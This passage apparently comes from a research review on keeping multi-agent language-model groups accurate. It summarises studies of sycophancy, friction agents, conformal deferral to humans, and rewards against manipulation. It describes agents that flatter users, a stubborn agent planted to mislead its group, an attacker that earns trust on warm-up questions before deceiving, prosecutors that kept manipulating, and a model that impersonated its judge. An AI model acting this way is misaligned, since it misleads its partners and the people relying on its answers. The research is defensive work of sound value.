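Huang and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence with each answer, since people who restate an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Asking for ratings lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance by 18.7 percentage points on average, though it often helped the two weakest models. Confidence usually declined over several messages before a model switched, so developers could use the decline as an early warning.

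Training models to be less sycophantic can also make them reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a simulated user who suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with SMART, the study's reinforcement learning method, accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and still became less sycophantic.

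However, a hesitant suggestion without reasons is weak evidence, so a model might reasonably reject it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how models yield to unsupported pressure and how they revise answers on genuine evidence. Reducing yielding often reduced revision on evidence too, even when the researchers optimised for both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. They found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction that separates the two brought modest gains on one set of questions.

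Warning a model about one partner can also make it less receptive to others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used system prompts that discouraged deference to the user and mentioned nobody else. The models then adopted fewer positions from the user, but also fewer from a source described as reliable. Among frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Any training against misleading partners, including strategic risk aversion, therefore needs testing with partners that offer good evidence.

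### Making the group slow down

A group can settle on a wrong answer because nobody examines the reasons for it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) adds a "friction" agent to the conversation. This agent looks for points on which members' beliefs contradict each other and prompts them to reconsider, without giving answers.

The other agents may misunderstand or ignore the friction agent's prompt. In one task, a group sees cards marked D, A, 4 and 7. It must choose the fewest cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Suppose the group has chosen A and 4, and the friction agent points out that an odd card matters too. The group may add 7 but keep 4, which is still the wrong answer even though the advice was sound.

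Nath and colleagues prove that DPO and similar methods train the best friction agent only if its partners take up each intervention unchanged. Their alternative, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected interventions. It compares each pair twice, with and without a description of the group's disagreement in the prompt. Let ΔR and ΔR′ be the differences in log ratios from these comparisons, calculated as in DPO. The loss is the average of

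(1/(2β) − (ΔR + ΔR′))²,

so training pushes the sum of the two differences toward a fixed target. The researchers expect this to teach the model which disagreements matter. Their proof identifies a weakness in the other methods, but it doesn't establish that FAAF avoids it.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on interventions that GPT-4o had written and rated, then placed it in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents for ten turns. In half of the tests, they told the group to acknowledge each intervention without acting on it. A second task asked groups to deduce the weights of five blocks, and the researchers counted the statements that all members accepted.

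| How the friction agent was trained | Cards solved, group free to respond | Cards solved, group told not to act | Shared statements that were false, group free to respond | Shared statements that were false, group told not to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.5% | 28.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 7.1% | 7.8% |

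FAAF groups solved the card problem most often. In the blocks task, groups that were free to respond agreed on slightly more statements with DPO than with FAAF (5.7 compared with 5.1). But the share of agreed statements that were false was more than twice as high with DPO, so more agreement did not mean a better discussion.

Oddly, FAAF groups did better when the researchers told them not to act on the interventions. On the block task, they went from 5.1 shared statements to 8.3, with almost the same error rate. Nath and colleagues suggest that members refined their beliefs by repeatedly rephrasing what the friction agent had said. DPO's success rate on the cards didn't fall either, although the theory suggests that it would suffer most when partners disregard advice. (Its score with partial credit did fall, from 83.1% to 79.4%.)

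Every group in these comparisons had an intervention agent, so the results favour one way of training such agents over others but don't show that groups do better with one than without. All the group members were language models, and the friction agent added a message to every turn.

Developers could also train the other members. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) aims to teach agents to use helpful interventions and reject misleading ones. It hypothesizes that agents will learn to do this if they are trained for correct solutions with an added regularization term, without any direct reward for agreement.

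### Passing doubtful agreements to a person

If a group still agrees on a wrong answer, the system doesn't have to act on it. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces conformal social choice, which averages the probabilities that the agents state for each option and checks the averages against a cutoff to decide whether to act or ask a person.

Suppose developers want a list of plausible answers that includes the right one at least 80% of the time:

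1. The agents discuss nine questions with known answers. On average, they give the right answers probabilities of 95%, 90%, 88%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 30% and 10%.
2. The developers take the eighth-highest figure, 30%, as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, the system lists every option with an average probability of at least 30%.
4. If the list has one option, the system acts on it. If the list has several, a person chooses among them. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole case.

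The eighth figure works because a new question of the same kind, ranked with the first nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The right answer therefore reaches the cutoff at least eight times out of ten. With n known questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the figure in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose three agents all conclude that the shirt originally cost $96. They give $96 an average probability of 60% and $100 an average of 35%. A vote would return $96, but both prices pass the cutoff, so the case goes to a person. If the agents had given $96 an average of 75%, only that price would have passed, and the system would have acted on it.

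Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, aiming for its list of options to include the right answer 95% of the time. After four rounds, the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. The method would have stopped 81.9% of these agreements because its list contained more than one option. It would also have stopped 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements, so a reviewer would see about 480 wrong agreements and 1,095 right ones.

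In a separate test, the system acted as soon as only one option remained, without waiting for the last round. It deferred about 37% of all questions, though the share varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Wrong agreements stopped after the last round | Right agreements stopped after the last round | All questions deferred when the system could act early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
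| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

On law questions, the method stopped nearly every wrong agreement because it stopped nearly all agreements, right or wrong. On mathematics questions, the agents were unanimous and right 93% of the time, so a list with only their favourite answer almost met the 95% target. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so a system can satisfy it while still acting on most of its wrong agreements.

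A simpler rule, acting only when the leading option averaged at least 95%, did about as well. It would have stopped 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones. The conformal method adds the statistical guarantee and gives the reviewer a list of plausible answers. The guarantee applies after a round chosen in advance, but not when the system stops as soon as one option remains. It also assumes that the agents and the type of question stay the same, so developers have to set the cutoff again if further training makes the agents more persuasive or if one agent starts to manipulate the others after calibration.

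### When one agent never updates

Some agents may join a group to mislead it. In the idw press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), researcher Samira Abedini gives the example of an open network of agents from different companies. One company could configure its agent to keep arguing for the outcome the company wants, using only ordinary messages.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this situation with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how opinions form in groups. In each round,

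new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of partners' beliefs].

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and α is its reluctance to revise its current one.

Suppose agent A is certain of a wrong answer and never updates. Agents B and C initially give that answer no chance of being correct, have α = 0.5, and weigh their two partners equally. If γ is 0, their belief in the wrong answer rises to 25%, 44% and 58% over the first three rounds and then approaches 100%. A can persuade them without a good argument or a good reputation because it is the only agent that never updates. If B and C have γ = 0.2, they partly return to their initial belief each round, and their belief in the wrong answer levels off at 50%.

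Position in the network matters too. Let ψ be the share of an ordinary agent's final belief that comes from its partners. (For B and C with γ = 0.2, it is two-thirds.) In a group of six in which agents weigh their partners equally, a stubborn agent supplies more than half of the group's average final belief when:

- ψ exceeds 0.40, if all messages pass through the stubborn agent;
- ψ exceeds 0.77, if everyone talks to everyone;
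- ψ exceeds 0.87, if the stubborn agent talks only to a central agent that connects the others.

Abedini and colleagues found the same order in experiments with six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, where they told one agent to defend a random wrong answer for ten rounds. On questions the group could otherwise answer, the attacker made other agents abandon their initial right answers 65% of the time from the centre of the network, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24% from the edge. The model fitted to the agents' beliefs explained 85% to 98% of the variation in them. It also predicted the last three rounds fairly well from the earlier ones, though beliefs that have already settled are easy to predict.

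Making every agent more stubborn protects the group but prevents useful agreement. It also gives more influence to an honest agent that is wrong. Training an agent only to resist persuasion has the same drawback, because the agent affects its partners much as A does whenever it starts with a wrong answer. Adding ordinary agents dilutes an attacker's influence but requires more computation. When agents revise their answers alone, partners can neither mislead nor correct them.

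Abedini and colleagues also tried adjusting how much agents trust each other. They scored every agent on ten warm-up questions and told the others to weigh its messages by its score. For groups of GPT-5 mini agents, this cut the attacker's success from 19% to 2%. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and only then began to mislead succeeded 83% of the time, because the others trusted it. Checking a random fifth of the later questions reduced this to 35%, still above the 19% for an ordinary attacker with no defence. The checks also require known answers, and agents are told to follow trusted partners, not to examine their reasons.

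### Rewarding supported claims and sound reasons

Developers can also change the reward that encourages manipulation. Telling agents not to manipulate may not be enough, because the prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained could name the tactics they were supposed to avoid but still used them.

In CoSIR, Chen and colleagues tested a penalty for fabricated claims and a reward for supported ones. The training program held the full table of ratings, so it could check every statement. *PROVE* tested a reward for listeners that use verified evidence.

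A penalty for inventing sources can remove the incentive to do so even if some inventions go uncaught. In the earlier hypothetical example, if agent B can't judge arguments, pressure earns agent A more per disagreement than honest argument does. The advantage is 0.012 when A is right 60% of the time and 0.054 when A is right 95% of the time. Suppose A always applies pressure by inventing a source, and a checker deducts 0.1 whenever it catches one. The checker must catch more than 12% of the inventions to remove the advantage in the first case and more than 54% in the second. If it also penalises some honest messages by mistake, it must catch a larger share. The penalty could also move A to another kind of manipulation, such as taunts or selective quotation, which may contain nothing false for the checker to catch.

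Rewarding agents for sound reasons is harder because something has to judge those reasons. Sui and Hooi tested a reward for useful criticism that relies on the other agents to judge, and a persuasive critic may fool them. A separate model could grade the reasoning instead, but it would face the problem that Kenton and colleagues observed, in which a model without a critic learned to impersonate its judge.

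Developers could also reward an agent for how well its partner solves related problems afterwards. Agent A would earn nothing for getting B to change its answer from $96 to $100, but would earn a reward if B then solved a related problem, such as the one about the $90 jacket. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sui and Hooi tested this proposal. A could earn the full reward even if it added an invented pricing guide to a correct calculation, so developers would also need to penalize unsupported claims.
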